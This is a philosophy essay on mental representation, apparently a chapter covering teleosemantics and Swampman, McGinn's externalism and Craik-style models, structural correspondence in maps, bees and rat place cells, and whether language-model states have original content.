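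Other philosophers change the theory so that Swampman has beliefs, or soon will. Lalor (1998), in *Swampman, Etiology, and Content*, allows Swampman's states to acquire content as soon as there is a suitable causal reason why the structures behind them persist. Nicholas Shea also counts a state's past contributions to an individual's survival, and *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) recommends this as an answer to Swampman. Bence Nanay removes history altogether. On his view a trait has the function of doing whatever *would* contribute to the organism's fitness, so Swampman's eyes have functions from the start. The obvious worry is that this gives traits too many functions. It would help Anna if her ears could detect poison, but that isn't what they are for. Hundertmark (2023), in *The Dilemma of Ahistorical Teleosemantics*, argues that every version without history, including Nanay's,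 faces a dilemma because of the dispositions it requires.

Recent critics have turned from intuitions to scientific explanation. Rama (2024), in *The Phylogeny Fallacy and Teleosemantics*, asks whether teleosemanticists wrongly use evolutionary history to explain how a system works now. *What Really Lives in the Swamp*, published in 2025, uses Swampman to make this worry precise. In its thought experiment, Swampman goes to one neuroscience laboratory and Davidson to another, and the scientists don't know which is which. Both laboratories would study memory, navigation and perception with the same methods, and their models would predict and explain equally well. When an animal performs a task just as well and in the same way after researchers remove part of its brain, they infer that it wasn't using that part for the task. By the same reasoning, if explanations that mention representations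 work equally well for a creature without a history, they don't rely on history.

To answer this argument, teleosemanticists need to name something that the scientists could explain about Davidson but not about Swampman. It isn't enough to reply that Swampman is imaginary, or that our intuitions about him are mistaken, because the argument doesn't assume that he has beliefs. Nor does it help much to say that he starts learning at once, since the scientists could test him before he has had time to learn. The best candidate is probably malfunction. Suppose Davidson and Swampman are both slightly colour-blind. Scientists can say that Davidson's eyes fail to do what eyes are for. They would say the same of Swampman, but only because they take him for a human being with human ancestors. If psychologists need such judgments to say when a state misrepresents, history matters to their explanations.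 But if they only want to know how a brain produces behaviour, it's hard to see what history adds.

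## McGinn on function, externalism and mental models

A biological function may explain why a brain state is about caterpillars and not something else, but it doesn't explain how a brain represents caterpillars. In *Mental Content* (1989), Colin McGinn tried to explain both. In the first part, he argues that content depends on the world outside the thinker. In the second, he uses functions to explain this dependence, and in the third, he suggests that the brain represents the world by running models of it. Ian Hacking, who reviewed the book for the London Review of Books, found the last two parts the interesting ones.

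### Strong and weak externalism

Lumen Learning's *Concepts and Content* quotes McGinn as writing that for an externalist the mind is "penetrated by the world, configured by it". He distinguishes two forms of externalism. On Hacking's account, the strong form requires the thinker to interact with the thing she represents, while the weak form requires only that the thing exist. Suppose Anna has never come across a square. If strong externalism is true of shapes, nothing could look square to her, but if only weak externalism is true of them, something could, as long as there are squares somewhere.

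Macdonald (1998), in *Externalism and Norms*, draws the distinction differently. She takes strong externalism to require that the thing exist in the thinker's own environment, and weak externalism to require that it exist somewhere in the thinker's world. If there are squares in the next street but Anna never goes there, her situation meets Macdonald's strong requirement but not Hacking's.

Macdonald also says that McGinn rejects the strong form, but in a footnote she quotes, he writes that Twin Earth cases support strong externalism. He adds that for certain kinds of content he accepts only the weak form and denies that anyone could construct a Twin Earth case. Hacking reports that McGinn wholeheartedly accepts Putnam's argument about water. So McGinn seems to accept the strong form for thoughts about water and only the weak form for some other contents.

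McGinn warns in a footnote that internalism isn't necessarily true of a content just because nobody can construct a Twin Earth case for it. Macdonald's notes suggest why. Putnam put Twin Earth in our own universe, so whatever exists in Oscar's world exists in his twin's world too. Comparing the Oscars therefore can't show whether a thought depends on something merely existing. To find that out, we would have to compare Anna with a duplicate in a universe without squares.

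McGinn's later essay *Intentionality and the Inner* still defends externalism. He asks how a mental state can be private if something public is essential to it, and answers that the mental act is inner while its object is outer. For example, someone may know all the colours and still not know which colour another person is seeing.

### One shape as cause, another in behaviour

Weak externalism can't be a complete theory of content. Circles exist as well as squares, so the existence of squares doesn't explain why a state represents a square and not a circle. The state's causes might explain this, or the behaviour that follows from it might, and both usually involve the same shape. McGinn separates them by describing a perceiver in whom one shape causes an inner state that guides behaviour suited to another shape.

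Suppose squares put Anna into a state, S, which makes her grip things by their flat sides. A duplicate of Anna has always lived where the light bends so that round things cause S. When the duplicate reaches for a round plate, she tries to grip it by flat sides that it doesn't have, and drops it. If causes fix content, she correctly saw the plate as round, and it is puzzling that she tried to grip it by flat sides. If behaviour fixes content, she saw it as square, which explains why she dropped it.

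The second description seems better, so the case counts against theories that rely only on causes and against strong externalism about shapes. Both women see something as square, although one has been interacting with squares and the other with circles.

Martin Davies discussed McGinn's case in 1991 and returned to the subject in 1997. Jakab's *Revelation and normativity in visual experience* describes the later discussion, which uses an example from Tyler Burge. In this example, an animal shelters from the sun in dark strips of shadow. Its duplicate lives among cracks in the ground that look just like those shadows, and it falls in when it heads for one. It is natural to say that the duplicate mistook a crack for a shadow, so the two animals' states have the same content.

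If the shadows and cracks are so narrow that neither animal does anything about them, we might say that both states mean "shadow or crack", so their contents are again the same. A Twin Earth case for perception therefore has to change the behaviour as well as the cause.

### What the state is for

Behaviour by itself isn't a good guide either. If Anna is drunk, S may lead her to close her hands on empty air, which suits no shape, yet the box in front of her may still look square. We need to set aside behaviour that goes wrong, and one way is to ask what S is *for*.

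McGinn takes this idea from Millikan. According to Hacking, McGinn uses it to explain why externalism is true, saying that outside things help to fix the content of our thoughts because our kinds of thought evolved to relate us to our surroundings. S could then be about squares because its function is to fit Anna's actions to square things. When a round plate causes S, S misrepresents the plate. When Anna is drunk, S may still represent the box correctly, and the failure comes later, in her movements.

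This fits well with weak externalism, since Anna could inherit S and its function without ever having met a square. But functions depend on history, which seems to allow a Twin Earth case for shape. Davies constructed one, which Jakab describes. When Percy sees an ellipse as an ellipse, he is in a state S1. In an alternative situation, an optical distortion makes circles cause S1 in Percy's duplicate. The duplicate's nerves and muscles do just what Percy's do, but a second distortion, perhaps of gravity, bends his movements so that they suit circles. Both distortions have been present throughout the duplicate's evolution.

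Davies concludes that S1 represents an ellipse in Percy and a circle in his duplicate, since its causes, the behaviour it guides and its evolutionary history now all support that answer. If McGinn holds that functions fix content, it is hard to see how he could disagree. His own case shows only that a difference in causes isn't enough for a difference in content.

Jakab objects that Davies leaves out inference. S1 supports the conclusion that a shape has two axes of symmetry, which is true of an ellipse, whereas a circle has infinitely many. The duplicate's brain works just like Percy's, so however carefully he reflects on what he sees, he will conclude that circles have two axes. Jakab therefore prefers to say that the duplicate sees circles as ellipses but copes anyway.

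Davies had replied in advance that it begs the question to insist that the duplicate must see circles as having just two axes. He also admitted greatly simplifying the range of behaviour in the example, and this admission seems to matter more. Suppose the duplicate cuts a circle out of paper and folds it along a slanting line through the middle. He expects the edges not to meet, but they do. His behaviour suits circles only as long as he never does anything like this. So Davies's case may work for a very simple creature, but the more someone can do with a shape, the harder it is to reinterpret the state that represents it.

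### Craik's working models

According to Jakab, S1 resists reinterpretation because the visual system builds its representations of shapes out of parts, so the structure of S1 limits what a thinker can get out of it. McGinn relies heavily on another kind of structure in the third part of *Mental Content*. He takes his idea from the Cambridge psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed in *The Nature of Explanation* (1943) that an organism carries in its head a "small-scale model" of the world and of its own possible actions. The organism can then try out several actions in the model, choose the best, and prepare for events before they happen.

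Craik thought that this takes three steps: translation of an outside process into an inner one, an inner process that leads to a further state, and retranslation of that state into something outside. One of his examples of a model is Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of wheels and pulleys. The tide in a harbour is roughly the sum of several regular rises and falls. Take only the two largest, one due to the moon, which repeats every 12.42 hours, and one due to the sun, which repeats every 12 hours. Suppose that in some harbour the moon raises the water by up to 2 metres above its average level and the sun by up to 0.7 metres, and that both peaks coincide at hour 0. The height of the water after *t* hours, in metres above average, is then

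*h*(*t*) = 2 cos(360° × *t* / 12.42) + 0.7 cos(360° × *t* / 12)

The machine finds this height without anyone solving the equation:

1. *Translation.* The operator sets one wheel to move a pulley up and down by 2 centimetres and another to move a second pulley by 0.7 centimetres. Both pulleys start at the top.
2. *Inner process.* She turns a crank. The gears turn the first wheel once every 12.42 seconds and the second once every 12 seconds, while a cord that runs over both pulleys adds their movements together and moves a pen.
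3. *Retranslation.* After 174 seconds the pen is 1.3 centimetres above its middle position. She concludes that in 174 hours, about a week from the start, the water will be 1.3 metres above average.

At hour 0 the height is 2.7 metres. A captain whose boat needs 2 metres of extra water to cross the sandbar should leave then, because a week later even high tide will be too low. The machine covered the week in less than three minutes, so he can find this out in time.

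The predictor combines two oscillations as the sea does, though it doesn't look like the sea. Someone could work out *h*(174) with pencil and paper, but nothing on the page would rise and fall. Hacking illustrates the contrast with clocks. A digital watch represents the time somewhat as a sentence does, while the moving hand of a clock is an analogue of passing time. He reports that Craik attracted McGinn because Craik's models aren't made of anything like sentences. On McGinn's view, we can turn a model into symbols when we have some reason to, but it can be a model without them.

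In the case of a brain, suppose someone wants to cross a road. Her senses put certain brain processes into a state that corresponds to the position and speed of an approaching car. These processes then play out faster than the car approaches, once for stepping out now and once for waiting. The result then makes her step out or stay on the kerb.

Philip Johnson-Laird's *Mental Models* (1983), to which McGinn refers, extended Craik's idea to language and reasoning. Suppose someone tells Anna that the fork is to the left of the plate and the plate is to the left of the glass. She imagines the three things in a row and sees that the fork is to the left of the glass. She doesn't need a rule about what follows from "to the left of", because any row that fits what she has heard also fits the conclusion. If she hears instead that both the fork and the glass are to the left of the plate, two rows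 fit, so she shouldn't conclude that the fork is to the left of the glass or the reverse.

This explains how Anna reasons about the fork once she has a model of it, but not what makes it a model of the fork. Johnson-Laird later turned to the philosopher Charles Peirce, who thought that some signs, which he called icons, represent things by resembling them. Fowler (2015) argues in *Mental models and meaning* that this change answers older objections to the theory but is inconsistent, both internally and with the rest of Johnson-Laird's account.

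### What the function adds to the model

McGinn doesn't have to rely on likeness alone, because he also appeals to functions. Suppose the operator mistakenly sets the first wheel to 2.5 centimetres, so that the machine predicts tides of up to 3.2 metres. Even if some other harbour has exactly such tides, the machine has made a false prediction about this harbour rather than a correct one about the other, because the harbour master keeps it to predict the tides here.

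As in Cummins's chess program, the machine's function fixes its target, and the settings of its wheels fix how it represents that target. The machine's content is derived, because the people who built and use it give it its function. In a brain, evolution and learning would have to supply the function instead. According to Hacking, McGinn imagines that modelling first arose in our species for various purposes, and that each of us then modifies it in detail while learning to get around and communicate. If so, a brain's models might have original content, provided that likeness of structure can fix the part of that content that function doesn't.

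Egan (1992), in *Individualism, Computation, and Perceptual Content*, describes another of Davies's examples, which shows how much may depend on the function. A part of someone's visual system, the "visex", computes the shape of a surface from small differences between the images in the two eyes. Another creature has a physically identical part, the "audex", which computes certain properties of sounds. If we swapped the two parts, neither creature would behave any differently, and nothing else inside them would change.

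Egan concludes that a computational theory can describe what both parts do without mentioning surfaces, sounds or anything else in the creature's surroundings. Psychologists give such parts content that depends on the surroundings, but in her view the parts don't have that content essentially. She compares the role of this content in psychology to that of models in physics.

McGinn could reply that the visex represents surfaces because that is its function. But the swap makes it harder to say which function determines what a part represents. If a part keeps the function it had in its original owner, the transplanted audex represents sounds in a creature that is using it to see. It seems better to say that the audex takes on the function of the system it now serves. Millikan's appeal to consumers also supports this view.

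### Hacking's complaint

Hacking thought McGinn was imagining a science instead of reporting or starting one, and that even the imagining was "rather thin". He also doubted that the notion of a mental state does much to explain what people think and do, so he had little patience with McGinn's long first chapter on how to tell the contents of such states apart.

In his own example, a woman hears the telephone in the next room and is about to answer it when she remembers that it is probably the local organiser of her party, who wants her to canvass. She has already let him down once and can't bear to confess her disloyalty, so she lets the phone ring. It is clear which quantities the wheels have to copy for the tide, but much less clear what process in a brain could run parallel to disloyalty, or to the thought that the caller is *probably* the organiser. McGinn could say that she is using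 symbols here, but then an account of the symbols would have to provide most of the explanation.

In a letter to the magazine, McGinn called the review "distressingly glancing, and airily dismissive". He declined to argue the matter and said he had gone for a three-mile run instead. Hacking did grant that the book usefully supplements Putnam's *Representation and Reality*, which he reviewed with it. Putnam had devoted that book to arguing against his earlier view that mental states are like states of a computer program, while McGinn at least recommended an alternative.

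### Models that predict

Later research has made the proposal more detailed. In *The Mind as a Predictive Modelling Engine*, Williams (2018) takes three ideas from Craik: mental representations are simplified models similar in structure to their targets, the main function of these models is prediction, and the brain uses them to regulate the organism. He connects these ideas with work in neuroscience and machine learning on *generative models*, which represent how hidden causes produce sensory information. Such a model can therefore predict that information, and its errors can be used to improve it.

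The tide predictor can show how mistakes help. It predicted a high tide of 1.3 metres a week after the start. Suppose the harbour gauge reads 1.4 instead. At that point in the cycle the sun's effect works against the moon's, so either the sun's wheel is set too high or the moon's is set too low. The operator can find out which by taking a reading at the next highest tide, when the two effects add up.

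| Reading at the highest tide (prediction: 2.7 m) | What was wrong | New settings (moon, sun) |
|---|---|---|
| 2.6 m | the sun's wheel was too high | 2.0 cm, 0.6 cm |
| 2.8 m | the moon's wheel was too low | 2.1 cm, 0.7 cm |

The operator sees only the total height of the water, but by correcting her predictions she makes each wheel correspond to a separate cause. Williams thinks the neocortex, the outer layer of the mammalian brain, does something like this on a much larger scale. Its models would copy the network of causal and statistical relations among things in the body and the world, and would underlie perception, learning, action and imagination.

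This partly answers Hacking, because neuroscientists can now investigate whether particular brain circuits make predictions and correct themselves in the right way. The theory also gives content a part in explaining behaviour. If a person's abilities depend on prediction, and prediction depends on the accuracy of her models, then her abilities depend on the accuracy of her representations. Williams accepts that his theory doesn't solve every puzzle about representation.

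Prediction alone doesn't solve the puzzle of whether a thought is about a cow or the retinal image of the cow. The operator corrected the machine by reading the gauge, so she could treat the machine as a model of the gauge just as well as a model of the water. If barnacles jam the gauge, should the machine predict the true height of the water or the false reading? The captain needs the true height, because his boat has to float over the sandbar. Predicting what the senses will receive favours the water over the gauge only if the prediction serves some further purpose, which is a reason to keep McGinn's appeal to functions alongside Williams's predictive models.

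### McGinn and Ramsey

Craik's model, which prepares an organism for what is coming, is close to Ramsey's map, by which we steer. McGinn combines Craik's model with Millikan's functions, and his theory goes further than Ramsey's on several points.

| Question | Ramsey | McGinn |
|---|---|---|
| What carries the content? | the chicken's behaviour; in people, words or images together with a feeling of belief | processes in the brain, which needn't involve words |
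| What does use contribute? | for the chicken, the condition under which its behaviour is useful | the purpose for which the process evolved or developed through learning |
| What does structure contribute? | the order of the names in a sentence; he doesn't develop the comparison with a map | a parallel between the inner process and the one it models |
| What must the world contain? | objects for the names to mean, by a relation he leaves unanalysed | the thing represented, and in some cases the thinker must have dealt with it |

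Ramsey would have agreed with McGinn about the shape case. By the test he applied to the chicken, Anna's duplicate believes the plate is square, because her way of gripping it would be useful only if it were square.

Ramsey's maps and McGinn's models differ most in what happens between belief and action. A map is static, so someone has to read it to work out a route, whereas a model of Craik's kind runs by itself, and its result can lead directly to a movement.

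Models of this kind may also blur Ramsey's line between the map and general beliefs, which he took to be rules. In the tide predictor, the starting positions of the wheels record how things stand in the harbour at hour 0, so they are like a map. The gears, which make one wheel turn every 12.42 seconds and the other every 12, are more like a rule, since they take the operator from any state of the tide to the next. Ramsey kept generalisations off the map because nobody could take in an infinite map. The gears can give a height for any hour the operator cranks to, without listing infinitely many tides.

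## How a map or model can represent by its structure

Ramsey's maps and McGinn's models both rest on the idea that relations among the parts of a representation match relations among the things it represents. The relations among the parts may be distances between dots on paper, or movements of wheels in a machine like Kelvin's tide predictor. Such matches are very easy to find, which is a problem for the view that a match is enough to fix content, regardless of what caused the representation or what anyone does with it.

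### Three dots and three towns

Suppose Barton is 30 km from Ashby and 40 km from Corley, and Ashby and Corley are 50 km apart. A cartographer draws a dot for each town at a scale of 1 cm to 10 km.

There is a *structural correspondence* between a relation *V* among the parts of a vehicle and a relation *H* among things in the world if some function *f* assigns a thing to each part so that, for any parts *x* and *y*,

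*V*(*x*, *y*) if and only if *H*(*f*(*x*), *f*(*y*))

Here *f* takes each dot to the town whose name is next to it. *V* might be "is 3 cm from" and *H* "is 30 km from". On an accurate map, the condition holds for this pair of relations and for the corresponding pair at every other distance. If *f* also pairs parts and things one to one, the correspondence is an *isomorphism*.

Now suppose the cartographer puts Corley's dot in the wrong place.

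| Towns | On the map | Distance at 10 km per cm | Real distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ashby and Barton | 3 cm | 30 km | 30 km |
| Barton and Corley | 4 cm | 40 km | 40 km |
| Ashby and Corley | 6 cm | 60 km | 50 km |

The condition fails for Ashby and Corley. A driver in Ashby with enough petrol for 55 km will wrongly conclude that she can't reach Corley.

This is an error only because we settled the names and the scale before comparing the map with the ground. The map would perfectly fit any three villages 30, 40 and 60 km apart. It also puts the distances between the towns in the right order, so if it represented only which towns are closer together, it would contain no mistake. The layout of the dots therefore doesn't determine which places the map is about, or which relations among the dots represent something.

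### Why correspondences are cheap

The layout doesn't even have to look like a map. Take a cup, a spoon and a sock.

1. Pair the cup with Ashby, the spoon with Barton and the sock with Corley.
2. Choose any relation among the towns, such as being less than 45 km apart. It holds between Ashby and Barton and between Barton and Corley, but not between Ashby and Corley.
3. Call two of the objects "linked" if and only if the towns paired with them are less than 45 km apart. The cup is then linked to the spoon and the spoon to the sock, but the cup isn't linked to the sock.

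Being linked corresponds to being less than 45 km apart because we defined it that way. Any three objects would have worked, and so would any relation among the towns. A larger collection works too, since we can ignore the extra members. Ten objects can be paired with ten towns in 3,628,800 ways, and each pairing gives a correspondence.

Shea (2013), in *Millikan's Isomorphism Requirement*, asks why the Survey of India needed years of work to produce maps when pebbles on any parade ground already correspond to the towns of India. Shea's answer is that *some* relation among the pebbles trivially matches the distances between the towns, but it is very hard to get a particular relation, such as distance on a sheet of paper, to match them. A theory of content therefore has to say which relations count, and it can't do so by appealing to what the representation is about.

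### A car with a card inside it

One proposal is that the relations that count are those a system uses. Cummins describes a driverless car that has to get through a winding track without touching the sides. As the car moves, its rear axle pulls a slotted card through the car, and a pin in the slot steers the front wheels. If 1 cm of card passes the pin for every metre of track, and the track bends right after 3 metres, the slot has to bend right after 3 cm.

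A car could instead have feelers that turn its wheels whenever they touch a wall. A feeler's position varies with the wall's, so a crude causal theory would count it as a representation. William Ramsey, in *Representation Reconsidered* (2007), sets a higher standard, which he calls the job description challenge. Anyone who calls a state a representation has to explain what it does in the system that makes it function as one. Ward (2026) connects this with the view that a physical state is a representation because of the job it does within the larger system. As Sprevak explains, William Ramsey thinks that many states that scientists call representations are only causal relays, and that science would lose little by describing them as relays. The feeler looks like a relay. The card does more because it stands in for the track, and the car gets round the bends only if the shape of the slot matches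 theirs.

Appealing to use also handles the example of the cup, the spoon and the sock, since no system uses the relation of being linked. But Cummins, who came up with the car example, thinks that use fixes only a representation's target and that its content depends on structure alone. On his view, the content of the misdrawn map is a layout in the proportions 3, 4 and 6, and the map is wrong because its target has the proportions 3, 4 and 5.

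*The scientific use of 'representation' and 'function'* (2008) reports Cummins's complaint that theories based on use make scientific explanations vacuous. If the card represents the track *because* it gets the car through, we can't then explain the car's success by saying that the card represents the track correctly. *Representation and unexploited content* adds that a representation can have content which its owner can't yet exploit. For example, a walker may own a map for years before she learns to read its contour lines and can tell from them how steep the hills are. The map seems to have represented their steepness all along.

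The walker's map is a special case because other people could read it. A brain has no other readers, and countless relations among its parts play no role in what it does. Cummins would have to say which of these relations already carry content, and the cup and the spoon show that structure alone can't settle this. His charge of vacuity can be avoided, because anyone with a ruler can check whether the slot matches the track before the car moves. The match can therefore help explain the car's success, even if it carries content only because the car uses it.

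### Millikan's bees

Millikan requires a correspondence between a whole range of signals and a range of conditions, and she sometimes writes as if this correspondence were the basic relation of representing, with functions needed only to explain error. Shea argues that in her theory the functions alone determine what a signal represents. In his simplified example, bees learn from another honeybee's dance how far away the nectar is.

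| Waggles in the dance | Regular rule | Irregular rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 m | 75 m |
| 2 | 150 m | 300 m |
| 3 | 100 m | 60 m |
| 4 | 75 m | 150 m |
| 5 | 60 m | 100 m |

Under the regular rule, the distance is 300 metres divided by the number of waggles. If the watching bees evolved to fly 100 metres after three waggles, three waggles mean that there is nectar at 100 metres. Had they evolved to fly 60 metres, the same dance would have meant 60 metres. Both columns are correspondences, and the way the bees evolved to react determines which one gives the dance its meaning. So Millikan's theory derives the correspondence from the bees' reactions rather than starting from it. Shea takes this as a defence of Millikan, because it is then no objection to her theory that correspondences are easy to find.

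Regularity also matters because it gives content to signals that have never been used. Even if no bee has ever made six waggles, the regular rule gives them the content that there is nectar at 50 metres, while the irregular rule gives them no content.

But a watching bee doesn't compare one dance with another. It reacts to the dance in front of it, and the irregular rule would serve it just as well if the dances were equally reliable. Shea, by contrast, traces several routes on his map of Oxford, measures them and takes the shortest, so he uses relations among the parts of a single map to find out about relations among places.

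### Shea's exploited correspondences

Shea has since built a theory on this contrast. A correspondence between *V* and *H* gives content to the parts of a system if three conditions hold:

1. The system is systematically sensitive to *V*, so that it treats any parts related by *V* in the same way.
2. *H* matters to something that the system has the function of doing.
3. The correspondence directly helps to explain how the system manages to do it.

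Roughly, Shea counts an outcome as a function if a system produces it from a variety of starting points and circumstances, and if evolution, learning or the outcome's contribution to the individual's own survival has helped to establish this behaviour. A function can therefore arise without natural selection. For example, a rat that keeps finding food in a certain corner can acquire, within an afternoon, the function of reaching that corner.

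The first condition excludes the cup and the spoon, since nothing responds to whether they are linked. Shea adds that *V* must exist independently of the system's reactions. Otherwise a machine that looks up each response in a list would qualify, because we could call two symbols "related" whenever they lead to similar responses. The correspondence doesn't have to be exact. A map with one dot slightly out of place can still explain why a traveller usually takes a short route, even though it misrepresents the distances to that dot.

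### The rat's hippocampus

Shea's main example is the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory and navigation. Researchers recording from single neurons there while a rat explores an enclosure find *place cells*, each of which fires when the rat is in a particular spot. One cell might fire in the top right-hand corner and another halfway down the left-hand side. Together, the cells indicate the rat's location very accurately.

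This isn't yet a map. Each cell could be a separate signal, like the vervet monkey's alarm calls for eagles, leopards and snakes. Nor are the cells laid out in the brain as the places are in the enclosure. The important relation is *co-activation*: cells for nearby places tend to activate each other. Three findings suggest that rats make use of it:

- When a rat is resting or asleep, its place cells fire in sequences that match routes it has taken before.
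- Before a rat sets off, they fire in sequences that match the route it is about to take.
- These advance sequences lead to places where the rat has found food, or where it can see that someone has put some.

Shea hypothesizes that the rat runs through several sequences that end at the food and follows the one with the fewest steps. If so, co-activation represents nearness, because it corresponds to nearness and this correspondence explains how the rat gets to the food efficiently from many starting points.

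The findings also fit other hypotheses. Camp (2021), in *Representation in Cognitive Function by Nicholas Shea*, describes three ways a rat might find its route. The verdicts in the table are from Shea's (2021) reply, in *Representation in Cognitive Science*.

| How the rat finds a route | Does co-activation represent nearness? | Is it like a map? |
|---|---|---|
| It strings together entries from a list of pairs of places, and counts the steps | no | no |
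| It replays separate sequences and compares how long they take | yes | only slightly |
| Activity spreads from the starting place through all the connected cells until it reaches the goal | yes | yes |

A rat that uses the list has something like a set of sentences, and it could overlook a route or copy one wrongly. A rat that lets activity spread can't make those mistakes, but it keeps no lasting record of each route. Shea agrees that the evidence doesn't yet decide between these mechanisms. He also concedes to the neuroscientist John Krakauer that there is no conclusive evidence that the sequences cause the rat's choice, though he cites newer work on humans that supports a causal role. A convincing test would be to alter the connections between place cells and see whether the rat's route changed to match.

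Philosophers also disagree about whether this is a separate way of representing. Artiga (2026) uses "structuralism" for the view that mechanisms which exploit a correspondence differ significantly from detectors and are paradigm cases of representation. Facchin notes that others think structural representations and indicators are the same. One reason to think so is that a rat's place cells become connected through learning as it walks around, so a connection between two cells carries information that their places are close together. Shea replies that a new place cell could represent a spot just through its connections to other cells, before it had ever responded to that spot. An unlabelled dot on a map represents a place in the same way. This seems a good reason to treat structure as a separate source of content. But structure adds to the content that causes provide and doesn't replace it,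 because the other cells still represent their own places by responding to them.

### Beliefs as maps or as sentences

Even if rats have maps, human beliefs might be more like sentences. David Lewis thought they might not be. He called "beliefs" a bogus plural because, on this view, a person has one system that represents the world as a whole. David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson defend a similar view in *Philosophy of Mind and Cognition* (1996).

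The best argument for maps is that beliefs change together. Ten towns have 45 distances between them. If Anna learns that one town is further north than she thought, she can correct nine distances by moving one dot. With a list of sentences, she would have to revise all nine and might forget one. Camp points out that placing the dots represents all these relations at once, so the relations get a "free ride". Some inconsistencies are also impossible to draw. Someone could write that Barton is 30 km from Ashby, Corley is 40 km from Barton, and Ashby is 80 km from Corley, but three dots can't be placed 3, 4 and 8 cm apart.

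People hold inconsistent beliefs, however. Lewis once believed that a street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the railway nearby ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. He explained this by saying that his beliefs were divided into fragments, which he used on different occasions. A defender of maps can say that Lewis had several maps and never combined them. But the more maps someone has, the less we can rely on a single map to explain why beliefs change together.

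Maps also have trouble with some things that sentences express easily.

*Negation.* If a map shows no petrol station at Corley, there may be none, or the cartographer may not have checked. Michael Rescorla argued in 2009 that maps and sentences differ in a basic way, because we usually take a symbol's absence from a map to mean that the thing isn't there, whereas leaving a sentence off a list doesn't deny it. Anna could draw a crossed-out pump at Corley to show that it has no station, but the cross gets its meaning from a convention and not from its position.

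Disjunctive beliefs can be hard to represent on a single map. Anna may know that the only petrol station is in either Barton or Corley. She could draw a dotted pump at each town to show that the station might be there. But if she also knows that the only hospital is in whichever of these towns has no petrol station, dotted symbols for both at each town won't show that. She could instead draw two maps and treat both as open possibilities, which amounts to Ramsey's table of possibilities with a map for each open row. Five unrelated questions with two possible answers each would take 32 maps, but only five short sentences. The maps are also alternatives only because of how she treats them.

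If Anna draws a church beside every town on the map, she hasn't represented that every town has a church, because there are towns beyond the map's edge. She also can't represent that some town or other has a church without picking one, because she has to put the symbol somewhere. This supports Ramsey's view that generalisations are rules for judging and not parts of the map.

Sentences can also combine almost any subject with any predicate. *Predication as Structural Representation; Concepts as Information Compression-Decompression Hubs* reports that Shea contrasts this with contour lines. Their spacing already represents the slope of the ground, so a cartographer can't also use it to represent rainfall.

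Perhaps we shouldn't expect all beliefs to have the same format. *Using and understanding maps* argues that even maps don't all fit a single notion of representation, which is awkward for philosophers who model belief on maps. Camp expects thought to take many forms. Anna may well use something like a map to find her way to Corley and something like a sentence to remember that every town has a church.

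### Is content only a gloss?

Egan would say that none of this shows which content a brain state really has. According to one theory of how people reach for things, the brain subtracts the position of the hand from the position of the target. If Anna's hand is 10 cm to her right and 20 cm in front of her, and a cup is 30 cm to her right and 45 cm in front, her hand has to move 20 cm to the right and 25 cm forward. A sailor could do the same subtraction to plot a course. Egan holds that the mechanism essentially represents numbers or vectors, because saying what it computes involves saying that it represents them. The claim that it represents a hand and a cup is an "intentional gloss", which scientists add to show how the subtraction helps Anna pick up the cup.

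The choice of gloss depends partly on convenience. Egan imagines a visual device whose states vary with the edges of objects on Earth. On a Twin Earth where light behaves differently, the states of an identical device vary with shadows. A textbook for both planets could say that the device represents "edgedows", a category that includes edges and shadows. This would be just as accurate, but readers on Earth would find it harder to follow. Egan doesn't think correspondences settle the matter, because they are easy to find. She agrees that use is crucial, but thinks that a state misrepresents only relative to the task that scientists want to explain. If the device responds to a shadow on Earth as it would to an edge, it may still have done the mathematics correctly.

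She could treat the rat the same way. The theory itself would describe cells that find the shortest path through a network, and any reference to places would be part of the gloss.

Shea (2013), in *Naturalising Representational Content*, responds to the general view that content is just a useful notation. A system's states have real relations to things in its environment. They vary with some and affect others, and the system has learned or evolved to do certain tasks. If content consists of such relations, it is as real as they are, and it helps to explain how a process inside the system succeeds at a task outside it. Bechtel (2016) adds that neuroscientists studying place cells explicitly aim to identify representations, which for them "are not mere glosses".

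Egan can say that neuroscientists misdescribe what they are doing, so their view of their own work doesn't refute her. She can also reply to Shea that her theory already includes the relevant facts about the environment, which leaves content nothing to explain. But on Shea's hypothesis, one of those facts is that closely connected cells correspond to nearby places. If we replaced nearness with, say, similar brightness, we could no longer explain directly how the rat reaches its food so quickly. If the content consists in this correspondence, the scientist isn't free to choose a different correspondence.

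The details of the content are less constrained. Connections between cells might represent exact distances in centimetres, or only that places are near or far apart, and several such descriptions might explain the rat's success equally well. Shea accepts that, if so, the content is indeterminate between them. A scientist can then choose whichever is easiest to use, and in this case Egan's gloss seems to be no more than that choice.

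## Whether artificial systems meet the conditions

People build vending machines and tide predictors for a purpose, and on the common view these machines have only the content that people's purposes give them. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are a harder case because nobody designs their inner states one by one. A language model is a large network of simple units joined by connections of different strengths. It turns each word into a *vector* (a long list of numbers), transforms the vectors through many layers, and outputs a probability for every word that could come next.

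Developers usually train a chatbot in two stages (Millière and Buckner 2026, *The Philosophy of Language Models*). In *pre-training*, an algorithm compares the model's predictions with the words that come next in an enormous collection of text, and adjusts the model's connections to make those words more probable. In *fine-tuning*, people compare the model's responses, and further adjustments make it more likely to produce the kind they prefer.

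In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad compared older computer programs to someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, where every definition leads only to more symbols. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, raise the same worry about vectors. They ask how the states of a model that has only received text could have original content, that is, how they could be about dogs or rainstorms independently of what readers take them to be about. They think that some models' states do have such content, but they don't claim that models understand anything. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks why such content matters if it isn't evidence of understanding. One answer is that a model's states could then misrepresent things, as a frog's can, whether or not the model or the frog understands anything.

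### Causes that run through text

The final version, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), sets two conditions. A state must carry information about something in the world, and a history of selection must have given it the function of carrying that information.

The information can reach a model through people. A farmer sees what cows eat and writes about it, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's connections to fit what he wrote. If cows ate fish, people would have written something else and the connections would be different. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that we also depend on such long chains when we learn about quarks and ancient cities from books and instruments. They accept that a model differs substantially from us because it depends on these chains completely.

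The crudest causal theories don't fit this case well, because people often write about things that aren't there. On Dretske's account of information, the word "cow" doesn't carry the information that a cow is nearby, just as a beaver's splash doesn't carry the information that there is danger. A defender can reply that texts carry information about what cows are generally like, not where they are. But the word "cow" is also a link in the causal chain from cows to the model, and it is closer to the model than any cow is. As with the cow and the retinal image, causes alone give no reason to say that the model represents the cow rather than the word.

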